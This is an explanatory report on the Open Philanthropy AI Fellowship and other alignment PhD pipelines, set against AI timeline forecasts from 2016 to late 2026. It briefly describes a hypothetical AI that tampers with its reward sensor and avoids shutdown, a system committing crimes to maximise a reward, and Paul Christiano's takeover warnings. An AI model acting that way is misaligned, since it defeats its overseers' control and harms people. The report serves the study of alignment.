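# PhD fellowships and training programmes for AI alignment built on the expectation of long research careers

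## The alignment field around 2016 and how forecasts shortened

AI alignment is the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. From about 2015 to 2022, the funders and career advisers who cared about alignment expected the work to take decades. They encouraged students to take doctorates in machine learning and funded some of them. The best-documented scheme is the Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship, which named 41 fellows in five yearly classes from 2018 to 2022. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

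*Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, gave non-technical readers an example of an alignment problem. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a numerical reward. The AI company DeepMind used it to build a program that played Atari games well, with the game score as the reward. A much more capable system, with access to more than a video game, could instead alter the sensor that reports the reward so that it always shows the maximum, and avoid being switched off. That would formally solve the problem the programmers had set, but probably not in the way they wanted. Karnofsky did not think such dangers applied to the systems of 2016, and alignment researchers were preparing for systems that did not yet exist.

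Very few people did this work. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), almost all AI safety work in 2014 took place at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which together spent $1.75 million. Spending roughly doubled in 2015 and again in 2016, to about $6.6 million. Even then, the largest group, at MIRI, had seven research fellows. Google DeepMind probably came second with three or four full-time researchers, most of whom had joined at the end of the year.

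Estimates of the field's total headcount are less certain. The data behind *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) implied about 50 people in 2015. A reader who remembered the period guessed 30 at most, and the author agreed that 50 was too high. If 30 is right, the Open Philanthropy fellowship later named more people than had worked in the whole field in 2015. The author estimates about 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, counting policy work as well as technical research.

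### The doctorate and the pipeline

Around 2016, a machine learning PhD was the normal way into any kind of AI research. Doctoral students learned to do research in university groups, where they had a supervisor, co-authors and a route to the main conferences. Industrial labs filled most of their research scientist posts with people who had PhDs. People without one more often joined as engineers, though OpenAI in particular hired some researchers without PhDs.

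People in alignment had their own reasons to want researchers with that training. Karnofsky saw little overlap between safety organisations' staff and people with substantial experience of mainstream machine learning, and he wanted top mainstream researchers to take leading roles. MIRI's technical agenda put little emphasis on deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI. AI Impacts wanted more principal investigators to carry forward the agenda of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that framed safety questions in machine learning terms. Principal investigators are senior academics who run their own research groups, and in computer science almost all of them have doctorates.

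The pipeline is the sequence of stages through which a newcomer becomes a research lead. It starts when a student hears of the problem and decides to work on it. Doctoral programmes and funders then select among applicants, largely on the strength of earlier research. Most students spend a year or two on courses and work in someone else's lab before they can compete. The next stage is training through a PhD, which typically takes five years or more in the United States. Towards the end of the PhD, or just after it, the student produces a first piece of independent work, choosing a question and answering it without a supervisor's plan. In the last stage, the researcher becomes a research lead, who picks the questions and directs the contributors who carry out the experiments.

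A researcher takes about five years to get from the start of a PhD to independent work, and closer to ten to get from first interest to directing others. For example, an undergraduate who came across alignment in the autumn of 2016 might apply for a PhD in December 2017, start in September 2018, graduate in 2023 or 2024 and run a small team by 2026. Funders can pay for more places at each stage, but they can't easily move one person through the stages faster, because admissions committees want research experience and hiring committees want papers. Doctoral students still contribute during these years, since they usually publish well before they graduate.

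### Long forecasts, 2016 to 2022

Whether ten years is too long depends on when transformative AI arrives. Karnofsky defined the term as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. People in the field call their estimates of its arrival date "timelines".

Forecasters state timelines as medians or as tail probabilities, and readers often confuse the two. A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the technology is as likely as not to have arrived. A tail probability is the chance that it arrives by some date well before the median. Open Philanthropy's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was a tail probability. Karnofsky also thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than a century away.

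In 2016, AI experts expected even some narrow skills to take decades. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisits a survey from that year in which experts predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Their median date was 2022 for a machine that could handle telephone banking as well as a human, and 2036 for one that could decipher an unknown language with the help of something like the Rosetta Stone.

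Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, recalled in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* that she wrote the best-known forecast of the period mainly between May 2019 and July 2020, roughly between the releases of OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Her report, posted in September 2020, used analogies with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the estimates ranged from about 10^24 operations, based on what a human brain performs over a lifetime, to 10^52, based on all the computation evolution needed to produce that brain. Cotra weighted the analogies and then estimated when somebody could afford such a training run, given cheaper hardware, more efficient algorithms and a growing willingness to spend. Her median was about 2050, with a 15% probability by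 2036. On that median, a student who started a PhD in 2020 and finished in 2025 could expect another 25 years of useful research.

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her most important reason was that she now thought a model would only need to automate most of AI research, rather than do nearly all the work of a remote scientist. She argued that if the field needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, but first built AI developers that sped up its work tenfold, the ten years would become one. A reader objected that computing power limits large experiments more than people do, so automating the people would speed up the work by much less than that. The same disagreement resumed in 2026, this time with data.

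Epoch AI compared Cotra's new estimate with others from about the same time. It interpolated some of the probabilities, and the forecasters did not all define the event the same way.

| Forecast | When made | Tail probability | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological-anchors model | 2020 | 8% by 2030 | 2052 |
| Karnofsky's personal estimate | 2021 | more than 10% by 2036 | about 2060 |
| Survey of 738 machine learning researchers | 2022 | 12% by 2030 | 2059 |
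| Cotra's personal estimate | August 2022 | 15% by 2030 | 2040 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting platform | October 2022 | 29% by 2030 | 2039 |

The researchers' median was twenty years later than the Metaculus forecasters'. Only 17% of the researchers who received the survey answered it, so their figure may not represent the profession. Still, a student choosing a career in autumn 2022 could find respectable support for either date, and the later one left time for a doctorate and a long career.

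### From ChatGPT to late 2026

Expectations within the field had begun to change before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, as Cotra's revision and the Metaculus figure show. Many people outside the field date the change from that release.

By 2025 the median Metaculus forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, was June 2033. That was about eight years away, compared with about seventeen in October 2022. Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen cited the 2033 date in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, written on behalf of Open Philanthropy, and said that the organisation's 2016 estimate, which had once felt very bold, now looked accurate or even conservative. On the Metaculus forecast, there was an even chance that AGI would exist before a student who first took an interest in alignment in 2025 was directing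 anyone's research.

Forecasts did not shorten every year. During 2025 some of the forecasters with the shortest timelines moved their medians a year or two later. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported little change in its views. The group had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. In its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), it judged that events were moving at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed.

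In November new evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers spent about eleven weeks analysing internal data from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). This is an estimate of current speed and gives no median or tail probability for an arrival date. It bears on timelines because METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, which is the feedback Cotra had described in 2022. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most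 informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast within a week. Its milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest timelines, had put even odds on reaching it before 2029. On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought it likely to arrive in 2027. They also gave a probability of 35 to 65%, depending on the forecaster, that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The group wrote in a hurry, warned of possible modelling errors and relied more on METR's report than on any other evidence. But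 the milestone deserves attention from anyone planning a research career, because it concerns the work that a machine learning PhD trains people to do.

Paul Christiano gave his warning in the same week. He heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that companies use to turn raw language models into assistants. His blog posts were already on Karnofsky's list of promising technical directions in 2016. On 9 November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant AI systems that pursue their own goals and "call the shots", with people unable to stop them (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

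In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2026) a week later, he put the chance of AI takeover within a year nearer 10% than 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) adds a three-year takeover figure of close to even odds if AI companies take no proactive steps. His figures do not convert directly into a date comparable with Cotra's, because the one-year figures are tail probabilities and because transformative AI could arrive without a takeover.

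Other informed people still give later dates. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at Cotra's report, places the dates now under debate between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and treats the report's original date in the 2050s as no longer plausible. Forecasters' recent record gives some reason to favour the early part of that range. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored predictions against the previous eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts and Todd himself had also underestimated it. Those who overestimated it were mostly heads of AI companies, and they did so only slightly.

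### Three cut-off dates

"Before timelines shortened" means different things to different people. For Cotra it means before the summer of 2022, and for much of the public it means before ChatGPT. The AI Futures Project made a large revision only last month. A judgement of long training based on a single date would depend too much on the circumstances of that date, so it helps to look at the same careers at the end of 2022, the end of 2024 and December 2026.

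A pipeline that takes five to ten years is bound to look poor if judged only at the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, because most of the people in it had not finished. A student who had started a PhD in 2018 was then in the fifth year. Judging the pipeline in December 2026 has the opposite bias. Even someone who started in 2020 has had time to graduate by now, but the pipeline also gets credit for four years of work done since ChatGPT, including work by people who had long since stopped planning for 2050. The end of 2024 falls between the two. Students who started in 2018 or 2019 had mostly had time to finish, and METR had not yet found that AI was speeding up the research itself.

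## Why funders chose to build a research field slowly

Open Philanthropy's staff said at the time that they funded five-year doctorates because they thought supporting doctoral students would help if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years. They judged their AI grants largely by that test, though they did not claim to be confident about when the technology would arrive.

### The estimate of 10% by 2036

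In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would not bring the organisation's estimate below 10%, but highly confident only that it would stay above 1%.

To make the forecast easier to judge, he listed three developments that would probably count as transformative. In the first, AI systems do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that sets off a new industrial revolution. In the second, they do the work that makes up most of the world's full-time jobs, or earns more than half its wages, for about what it costs to employ people. In the third, surveillance, autonomous weapons or another AI-based technology drives a change as large as an industrial revolution.

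Karnofsky didn't trust expert surveys much. He thought the best was one that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published in 2014, in which leading AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The median year they gave for a 10% chance was 2024, and the mean was 2034. Both dates supported his estimate, but he suspected that most respondents had answered without much thought.

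He gave more weight to long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were friends of his and early in their careers. Amodei now runs Anthropic. The advisers and three other young researchers listed the kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI could not, and considered what research might close each gap. The list was not obviously long, many of the problems looked as if they might share solutions, and none clearly needed decades of trial and error. Overall, the group's views suggested a probability of at least 10%.

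Outsiders could check very little of this. Karnofsky conceded that the conversations were mostly undocumented and that his advisers weren't a representative sample. As evidence that he wouldn't assign a 10% chance to just anything, he estimated at most a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years. Three years later, in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, he still counted the 2036 estimate among the debatable views that drove the organisation's priorities, and he planned to have new research staff examine the arguments on both sides.

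### Why 20 years counted as urgent

Karnofsky compared causes by expected value, so a 10% chance could be enough to make AI a priority. He thought the stakes were so much higher than those of the US policy issues he had studied that AI ranked above them even after he discounted heavily for the chance that nothing would happen within 20 years.

Karnofsky thought a philanthropist should treat a 20-year window as urgent. Foundations can support work that is unlikely to succeed and takes a long time to produce results, and he believed that many of their past successes had come from helping organisations and research fields grow gradually. He called this work "necessarily slow", because the funder has to back people for their leadership and mission before anyone can say what they will achieve. Open Philanthropy already favoured the same approach in immigration and macroeconomic policy. Karnofsky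 would still have funded the area if he had thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible, but he would have given it lower priority.

For a long time he had doubted that early technical work was worth doing, because he expected the methods behind transformative AI to differ so much from current ones that today's research would be irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because this objection is weaker if the technology arrives within 20 years, and partly because researchers had shown him open problems that seemed worth working on whenever the technology arrived. He also reasoned that even if the research led nowhere, it would leave behind more people with strong technical backgrounds who had thought about the risks. He therefore put "pipeline building" on his list of planned grants, by which he meant programmes such as fellowships for people who would know both machine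 learning research and the risks in depth.

Some of the slowness had more ordinary causes. Karnofsky saw few grants that he could make quickly, and his organisation was shorter of senior staff time than of money. He also worried about annoying the researchers he hoped to recruit. He thought people might take all work on AI risk less seriously if a funder promoted particular lines of research without support from leading machine learning researchers. His team asked to speak with 35 researchers outside its existing circle, looking especially for sceptics, and had held 25 of these conversations by the time he wrote.

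In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), his colleague Luke Muehlhauser studied how other young fields had grown. He chose cases partly for their resemblance to AI risk research in 2016, and concluded that obvious methods such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres often work. He looked most closely at bioethics. American doctors had neglected medical ethics, so philosophers and theologians took it up, often in centres that foundations paid for. One of these, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, opened in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. When government commissions and courts turned to medical ethics in the 1970s and 1980s, these scholars were already the recognised experts, and they shaped the early laws.

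Muehlhauser also described two fields, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, that probably stunted their own growth. Their advocates sought popular attention before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields. The lesson for alignment was to work inside machine learning departments and keep on good terms with them, as PhD fellowships do.

Muehlhauser's cases are stronger evidence for fellowships than for patience. Bioethics grew quickly, and early staff of the Kennedy Institute wrote one of the field's founding documents within about seven years. His clearest example of patience is neoliberalism, whose backers spent decades on academic work and on spreading the ideas, but he doubted that their method would work as well for ideas that didn't benefit large corporations and their owners. He also drew candidates partly from collections of philanthropic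 success stories, so his phrase "often work" should not be read as a success rate.

### Professors, students and workshops

Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, compared two possible futures in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), a talk to an effective altruism audience. In one, transformative AI comes somewhat by surprise, and few people have spent their careers thinking about it. In the other, professional researchers, including some of the best people in machine learning and policy, have worked on the problem for some time and criticise one another's work. Dewey thought a good outcome was much more likely in the second case, so he set out to make the field larger and better.

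Dewey could also measure the field's growth. Funders can't compare how history would have gone with different grants to learn which ones improved the long-term future, but they can track how a field develops after each kind of grant. Dewey admitted that field growth might be the wrong strategy. Funders can use a headcount to see whether a fellowship attracted people, but not whether those people made AI safer.

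He was much more confident about how to build a field of alignment research than a field of AI strategy, the study of what governments and companies should do. Machine learning departments already employed people with the right skills for alignment, but he didn't know where to find strategists. Building the alignment field was difficult because several things had to appear at once. Students needed professors who could host them, professors needed students who wanted to work on these problems, and both needed workshops where they could discuss which questions mattered.

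Dewey had started by funding professors. His largest academic grants went to Stuart Russell and colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in Montreal. He had also invited grantees and potential grantees to give talks on alignment at a workshop, and he was pleased with how readily they took to the subject. Students had so far received support mainly through their professors' grants. In the autumn of 2017 he hoped to offer PhD students their own fellowship, a common form of support in machine learning. It became the Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship.

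He expected much of the best research to come from these students, because they would start thinking about alignment earlier in their careers and could explore a wider variety of problems. He also called the fellowship an experiment whose details the organisation would work out as it went along.

### What "short" meant in 2017

Dewey thought it obvious that funding PhD students would be useful if the alignment community had many decades to grow. He said it was also among the best ways to prepare for short timelines. PhD students already had many of the necessary skills, so he thought the quickest way to get more experts was to interest them in alignment as soon as possible.

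By short timelines he meant about 20 years. He said Open Philanthropy increasingly believed it could make the most difference if AI came that soon, and that a major test of its work was whether it would be useful if artificial general intelligence arrived "within the next 20 years or so". The funder was therefore planning for what it considered an early date, which still left time for a PhD and more than ten years of research afterwards.

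Others in the field used "short" in much the same way. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord recalls former OpenAI board member Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, "short" timelines meant something like 10 to 20 years, and people used them as a reason to start preparing (Ord, *Broad Timelines*, 2026). By 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus was only about eight years away.

The strength of Dewey's argument depends on whether the field has eight years or 20. The table uses two possible deadlines, 2036 and 2026, after which further research would no longer affect how transformative AI turns out. It shows how many years four people connected with a fellowship starting in 2018 would have between finishing a doctorate and each deadline. It assumes that a doctorate takes five years, an undergraduate needs two years to get into a programme, and a new PhD graduate needs two years to find a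 faculty job and take on a student.

| Person | Doctorate finished | Years left before 2036 | Years left before 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student two years into a PhD in 2018 who switches to alignment | 2021 | 15 | 5 |
| Student who starts a PhD in 2018 | 2023 | 13 | 3 |
| Undergraduate who first hears of alignment in 2018 | 2025 | 11 | 1 |
| First doctoral student of the person who started in 2018 | 2030 | 6 | none |

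Part of the argument still holds if the deadline is only eight years away. A student who already has the skills and changes topic gets five years of independent research, plus anything he or she publishes before graduating. But someone who starts a PhD at the beginning of the eight years doesn't have time to become a professor and see a student through, so the new researchers can't train the next generation. Undergraduates, whom career advisers were also encouraging, barely finish their PhDs in time. The funder gets some extra researchers, but little of the established profession that Dewey wanted in place.

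Another weakness of Dewey's test was that his talk did not separate what would help within eight years from what would help within 20. If something has a 10% chance of happening within 20 years, and that chance is spread evenly, it has about a 4% chance of happening in the first eight. In the survey that Karnofsky considered the best available, the median researcher gave a 10% chance by 2024, eight years after Karnofsky wrote. Karnofsky had reasons to distrust that number, but it was still a reason to ask about both periods.

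The fellowship was only one of many grants. Open Philanthropy also funded MIRI and had a partnership with OpenAI, which both employed people who could already do research. A funder that thinks advanced AI is unlikely to arrive early can reasonably put some of its money into work that would be too late if it did.

### Which work to do early and which to leave

For several years before the fellowship began, writers in the effective altruism movement had been arguing about the timing of work on existential risk. In 2014 Ord wrote *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* for the Global Priorities Project, a research group with links to Oxford. He asked when an hour of work on a distant danger does the most good.

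Ord's main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing distant problems clearly. Someone who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer may later find that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

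Other kinds of work lose value with delay. A movement heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if it changes course early. Education is useful for the rest of a career, so a degree is most valuable near the start. Recruitment compounds, because some recruits go on to recruit others. Ord suggested that an hour of early recruitment could produce a hundred hours of later work, though only until the movement had reached most of the people likely to join. He also considered research that has to be done in sequence. Adding people near the end can't fully make up for starting such work late, but Ord was less certain of this effect than of the others.

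He concluded that people worried about existential risk should spend the next decade mostly on strategy, training and growth, and leave most specialised research until later decades. He expected the best career advice to shift towards specialised research on the same schedule.

A doctoral fellowship combines several of these kinds of work. Training belongs early, as does recruitment if a fellow interests other students in alignment. The thesis is specific research, which Ord would mostly have left for later. On his reasoning, a fellowship in 2018 was worth funding more for the person than for the thesis, since someone who knows machine learning can change topics when the problem becomes clearer. He allowed for some early research, to learn whether a risk was real and to win academic attention. A reader who replied to the essay thought early research was more important than Ord did, because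 interesting research attracts people who want to do research, instead of the people who like to talk that talk about research brings in.

Ord's schedule depended on having a lot of time. He cited a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, and the leading researchers by 2050, and concluded that most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years ahead. If only eight years are left, someone starting a five-year degree will have just three years to use it. It is also easier to tell which research will be useful, because researchers can study systems much closer to the ones they are worried about. Both changes favour doing the research now.

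Matt Wage had been more impatient from the start. In *The haste consideration*, an essay for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Wage (2012) imagined that you spent two years persuading someone at least as effective as you to devote a career to doing good, when they would otherwise not have done so. You could then stop altogether, and the world would be no worse off than if you had wasted those two years and worked hard for the rest of your life. The next two years may therefore matter more than all the years after them. Wage concluded that starting a career with several years of study and no useful work is a major drawback.

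The argument is weaker than it seems, because if every recruit spends two years finding a replacement and then stops, nobody does the work they were recruited for. It also depends on a supply of willing people, which Ord expected to level off. But Wage did point out that Ord's advice to study early leaves out what the student could have done in those years instead. A doctoral student who works on alignment from the first year gives up fairly little, while one who plans to turn to it after graduating gives up all five years.

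Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put the disagreement into a model. Owen Cotton-Barratt worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and he compared an extra unit of work aimed at AI that arrives soon (S), within 20 years, with one aimed at AI that arrives later (L), in the 50 years after that:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here v is the value of the extra work, p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is the total work people will have done before they need a solution. The last fraction is inverted because returns diminish. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total effort adds roughly the same chance of solving it. One more year of work therefore raises that chance about ten times as much when the total is 100 years as when it is 1,000.

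Researchers at the institute gave estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. They thought early AI was much less likely than late AI, but expected the early case to receive only a tenth of the work. Multiplying the three medians gives 3.3, so by these estimates work on the early case is about 3.3 times as valuable as work on the late case. Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption, that work done now attracts more work and the field grows exponentially. In that model, the comparison depends on how much work people have already done on each case. The result is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on the late case about one and a half times as valuable.

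He didn't take either result at face value, because the individual estimates varied widely. Both results also depend heavily on the first number, the relative likelihood of early and late AI. If the two were equally likely and the other estimates stayed the same, one model would favour the early case by 15 to 1 and the other by 3 to 1. Forecasts have since moved in that direction.

Cotton-Barratt thought that encouraging people to take up careers in AI safety was better suited to the later case, because it could take decades to pay off. Two years later, Dewey argued that funding PhD students suited the early case too. They differed mainly over how long a newcomer takes to become useful. Dewey's view is more convincing for the students he had in mind, who could start on alignment almost at once, but Cotton-Barratt's caution made more sense for people who hadn't yet begun a PhD.

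In March 2026, Ord's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was 2038, and he gave it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. He guessed that people whose best option would take five to ten years to produce results, such as finishing a PhD, should still choose it about half the time. By then, he was arguing against people who had stopped considering such options.

### Open Philanthropy's account in 2025

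Looking back in 2025, Berger and Oehlsen emphasised uncertainty more than patience. They quoted Muehlhauser, who in 2020 could not say whether tighter regulation of AI would raise or lower the risk of a catastrophe. Given that uncertainty, they wrote, Open Philanthropy had funded academic research, policy institutions and talent pipelines, and had left grantees free to disagree with the funder and with one another. If nobody can yet tell which policies help, it makes sense to pay for people who can work out what to do later.

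The explanation fits policy better than it fits alignment. In 2017 Dewey already had two technical problems he wanted people to study: how AI systems could learn goals that are hard to measure, and how to make them reliable in situations unlike their training. He funded machine learning students because he thought he knew what researchers should work on and where to find them.

Berger and Oehlsen also wrote with more urgency than Karnofsky had. They wrote that society now had to build new fields of science and practice rapidly and meet new problems "on a deadline". Karnofsky's 20-year window had also been a kind of deadline, but he had still expected fields to grow slowly. Nine years later, Open Philanthropy wanted the same kind of growth in much less time.

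Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that the organisation was slow to act on its view that better AI systems had made technical safety research more valuable, and that it was now "playing catch-up". This admission is about recent technical grants, not the fellowship. The article, which appeals to other donors, also describes helping researchers to pursue PhDs or move into AI safety full-time as one of the most effective ways to add technical talent.

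Coefficient Giving has since sped up its grantmaking. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports shorter investigations and larger grants. Its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

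## How the Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship worked

Dewey's experiment began in May 2018, when Open Philanthropy named seven PhD students as its first AI fellows. It named a new class every spring through April 2022. The fellows studied in ordinary university departments under their own supervisors. Open Philanthropy paid them, covered their fees and planned to bring them together once or twice a year. It announced the first awards in *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) and published similar notices for each class from 2019 to 2022, each with a short biography of every fellow.

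### Eligibility, money and meetings

Full-time PhD students in AI or machine learning, and people about to start such a PhD, could apply from any country, according to a 2020 notice in UCSB GradPost, a newsletter for graduate students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, the call for the last round, Asya Bergal (2021) also welcomed students who already had funding, if the fellowship's mission and community appealed to them.

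Applications closed in the autumn. In 2021 the deadline was 29 October, referees had another week to send their letters, and the awards followed the next April. Most American doctoral programmes take applications in December, so undergraduates had to apply for the fellowship before knowing whether any department would offer them a place.

Each fellow received a stipend of $40,000 a year, another $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other research expenses, and payment of tuition and fees. These terms hardly changed, and Rutgers GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a university funding directory entry, lists the same package for the round that closed in October 2019. In that round and the next, funding lasted from the year of selection to the end of the fifth year of the PhD, so a student chosen towards the end of the second year could expect three more years of support. By 2021 Bergal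 was offering up to five years, with possible renewal afterwards.

Fellows were to learn about one another's work at the gatherings and meet other researchers who shared their interests. Ordinary scholarships don't include these, but Dewey added them because he believed the field needed students, professors and places to meet all at once. In its 2022 announcement, Open Philanthropy no longer promised gatherings, though it still wrote of building a community with "a culture of trust, debate, excitement, and intellectual excellence". It didn't explain the change, which may mean only that nobody had planned the next meeting.

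### The five classes

The amounts below are Open Philanthropy's estimates, at the time of each award, of its spending over five years. A fellow who left a PhD early would presumably have cost less.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Acceptance rate | Amount | Amount per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | about 3.9% | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | about 4.6% | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
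| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | about 2.6% | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 5 | 397 | 1.3% | $1,000,000 or $1,300,000 | $200,000 or $260,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | not given | unknown | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |
| All | 41 | | | about $8.7 million | about $212,000 |

The total uses the lower figure for 2021. That year Open Philanthropy wrote that it had chosen four fellows at a cost of $1 million, but it published five biographies. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, lists five fellows and $1.3 million. The extra $300,000 is roughly the five-year cost of one fellow, so Open Philanthropy probably added a fifth person late and updated only part of its text. If so, the five classes cost about $9 million, or $220,000 per fellow.

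Sources also differ on the 2018 total. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) puts the cost of the same seven fellows at $1,135,000, which is $110,000 less than Open Philanthropy's figure. *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow*, from Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, also gives a total of about $1.1 million. The lower figure was probably the first estimate, and Open Philanthropy seems to have raised it later. It warned that its totals depended on future tuition fees and exchange rates.

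The cost per fellow varied mainly with how much of the PhD remained and who else was paying. Stipend and research money came to $250,000 over five years, before tuition. The 2018 average of $178,000 would have covered about three and a half years even with no tuition, so most of that class must have been well into their degrees. The 2022 average is also low, but because the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, paid half the cost of five of the eleven fellows. Counting each of those five as half a fellow raises Open Philanthropy's average to about $216,000, close to the average for the whole scheme.

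The number of applicants more than doubled between 2019 and 2020, but the class grew by only two. Open Philanthropy chose the fewest fellows in 2021, when it had the most applicants on record, and did not say why. The classes may have stayed small because few applicants had both an excellent research record and a serious interest in the long-term effects of AI. Staff time may also have been a limit, since Dewey was the only grant investigator named for three of the first four classes.

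### Selection and the broad mandate

Open Philanthropy chose fellows by the same four criteria every year: a strong academic record, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and an interest in building their research around the large, lasting effects that AI might have. A good machine learning department might choose its students by the first three. The fourth set the fellowship apart, but applicants only had to show interest and did not have to promise to work on alignment or any particular problem.

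Open Philanthropy gave fellows what it called a broad mandate. They were to work out which kinds of research would be most valuable, discuss their ideas with other students and professors, and then do whatever they thought most likely to improve the outcome of progress in AI. According to the 2020 notice in UCSB GradPost, the fellowship was open to students interested in "any research topic within AI".

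On its page for applicants, Open Philanthropy suggested topics centred on alignment. It considered alignment important partly because it saw a reasonable chance that AI systems far more capable than people would be developed "in the next few decades". To find topics, staff imagined that someone had built such systems with the methods then in use, asked how the systems might fail to do what their designers intended, and looked for research that would help. Most of the topics fell into three groups.

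Two of the groups, reward learning and reliability, matched the problems Dewey had wanted people to study in 2017. Reward learning matters because a system told only to maximise the money in a bank account might commit crimes to do it. Reliability included good behaviour on inputs designed to cause failures. The remaining group was interpretability, the study of how a trained model works internally, which could let a supervisor check whether the model had learned the right goal. Open Philanthropy encouraged applications on other subjects and expected fellows to find directions it had missed.

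This freedom suited Open Philanthropy, which worried about putting off mainstream researchers and believed that good people would find good problems. The drawback was that the funder might pay for five years of machine learning research with little bearing on alignment. When a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum counted the fellows among early-career AI safety researchers, Catherine Olsson, who had selected the 2020 class with Dewey for Open Philanthropy, objected that most of them were not. The commenter replied that the justification for funding them must then be quite different, and left them out of the comparison.

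The commenter had a point, because if most fellows were not safety researchers when they were chosen, the number of fellows doesn't measure how many people the scheme added to alignment. The case for the fellowship then depends on how many later turned to the subject or influenced people who worked on it. Olsson's remark is consistent with the selection criteria, though, and Open Philanthropy had another way to pay students who were already committed to safety. In 2018 it also gave about $159,000 in scholarships to two AI researchers, as part of an effort to support "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers" in technical AI safety.

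Students could apply from any country, but the fellows came from a small number of universities. At the time of their awards, 12 of the 41 were at Berkeley or about to start there, and 11 were at Stanford. Thirty were in the United States, six in Britain, four in Switzerland (one of them jointly with a German institute) and one in Canada. Moritz Hardt at Berkeley advised four fellows, and Jacob Steinhardt, who had been one of Karnofsky's technical advisers in 2016, advised three. This concentration probably helped fellows form a community, but students in these departments were also among the most likely to find other funding.

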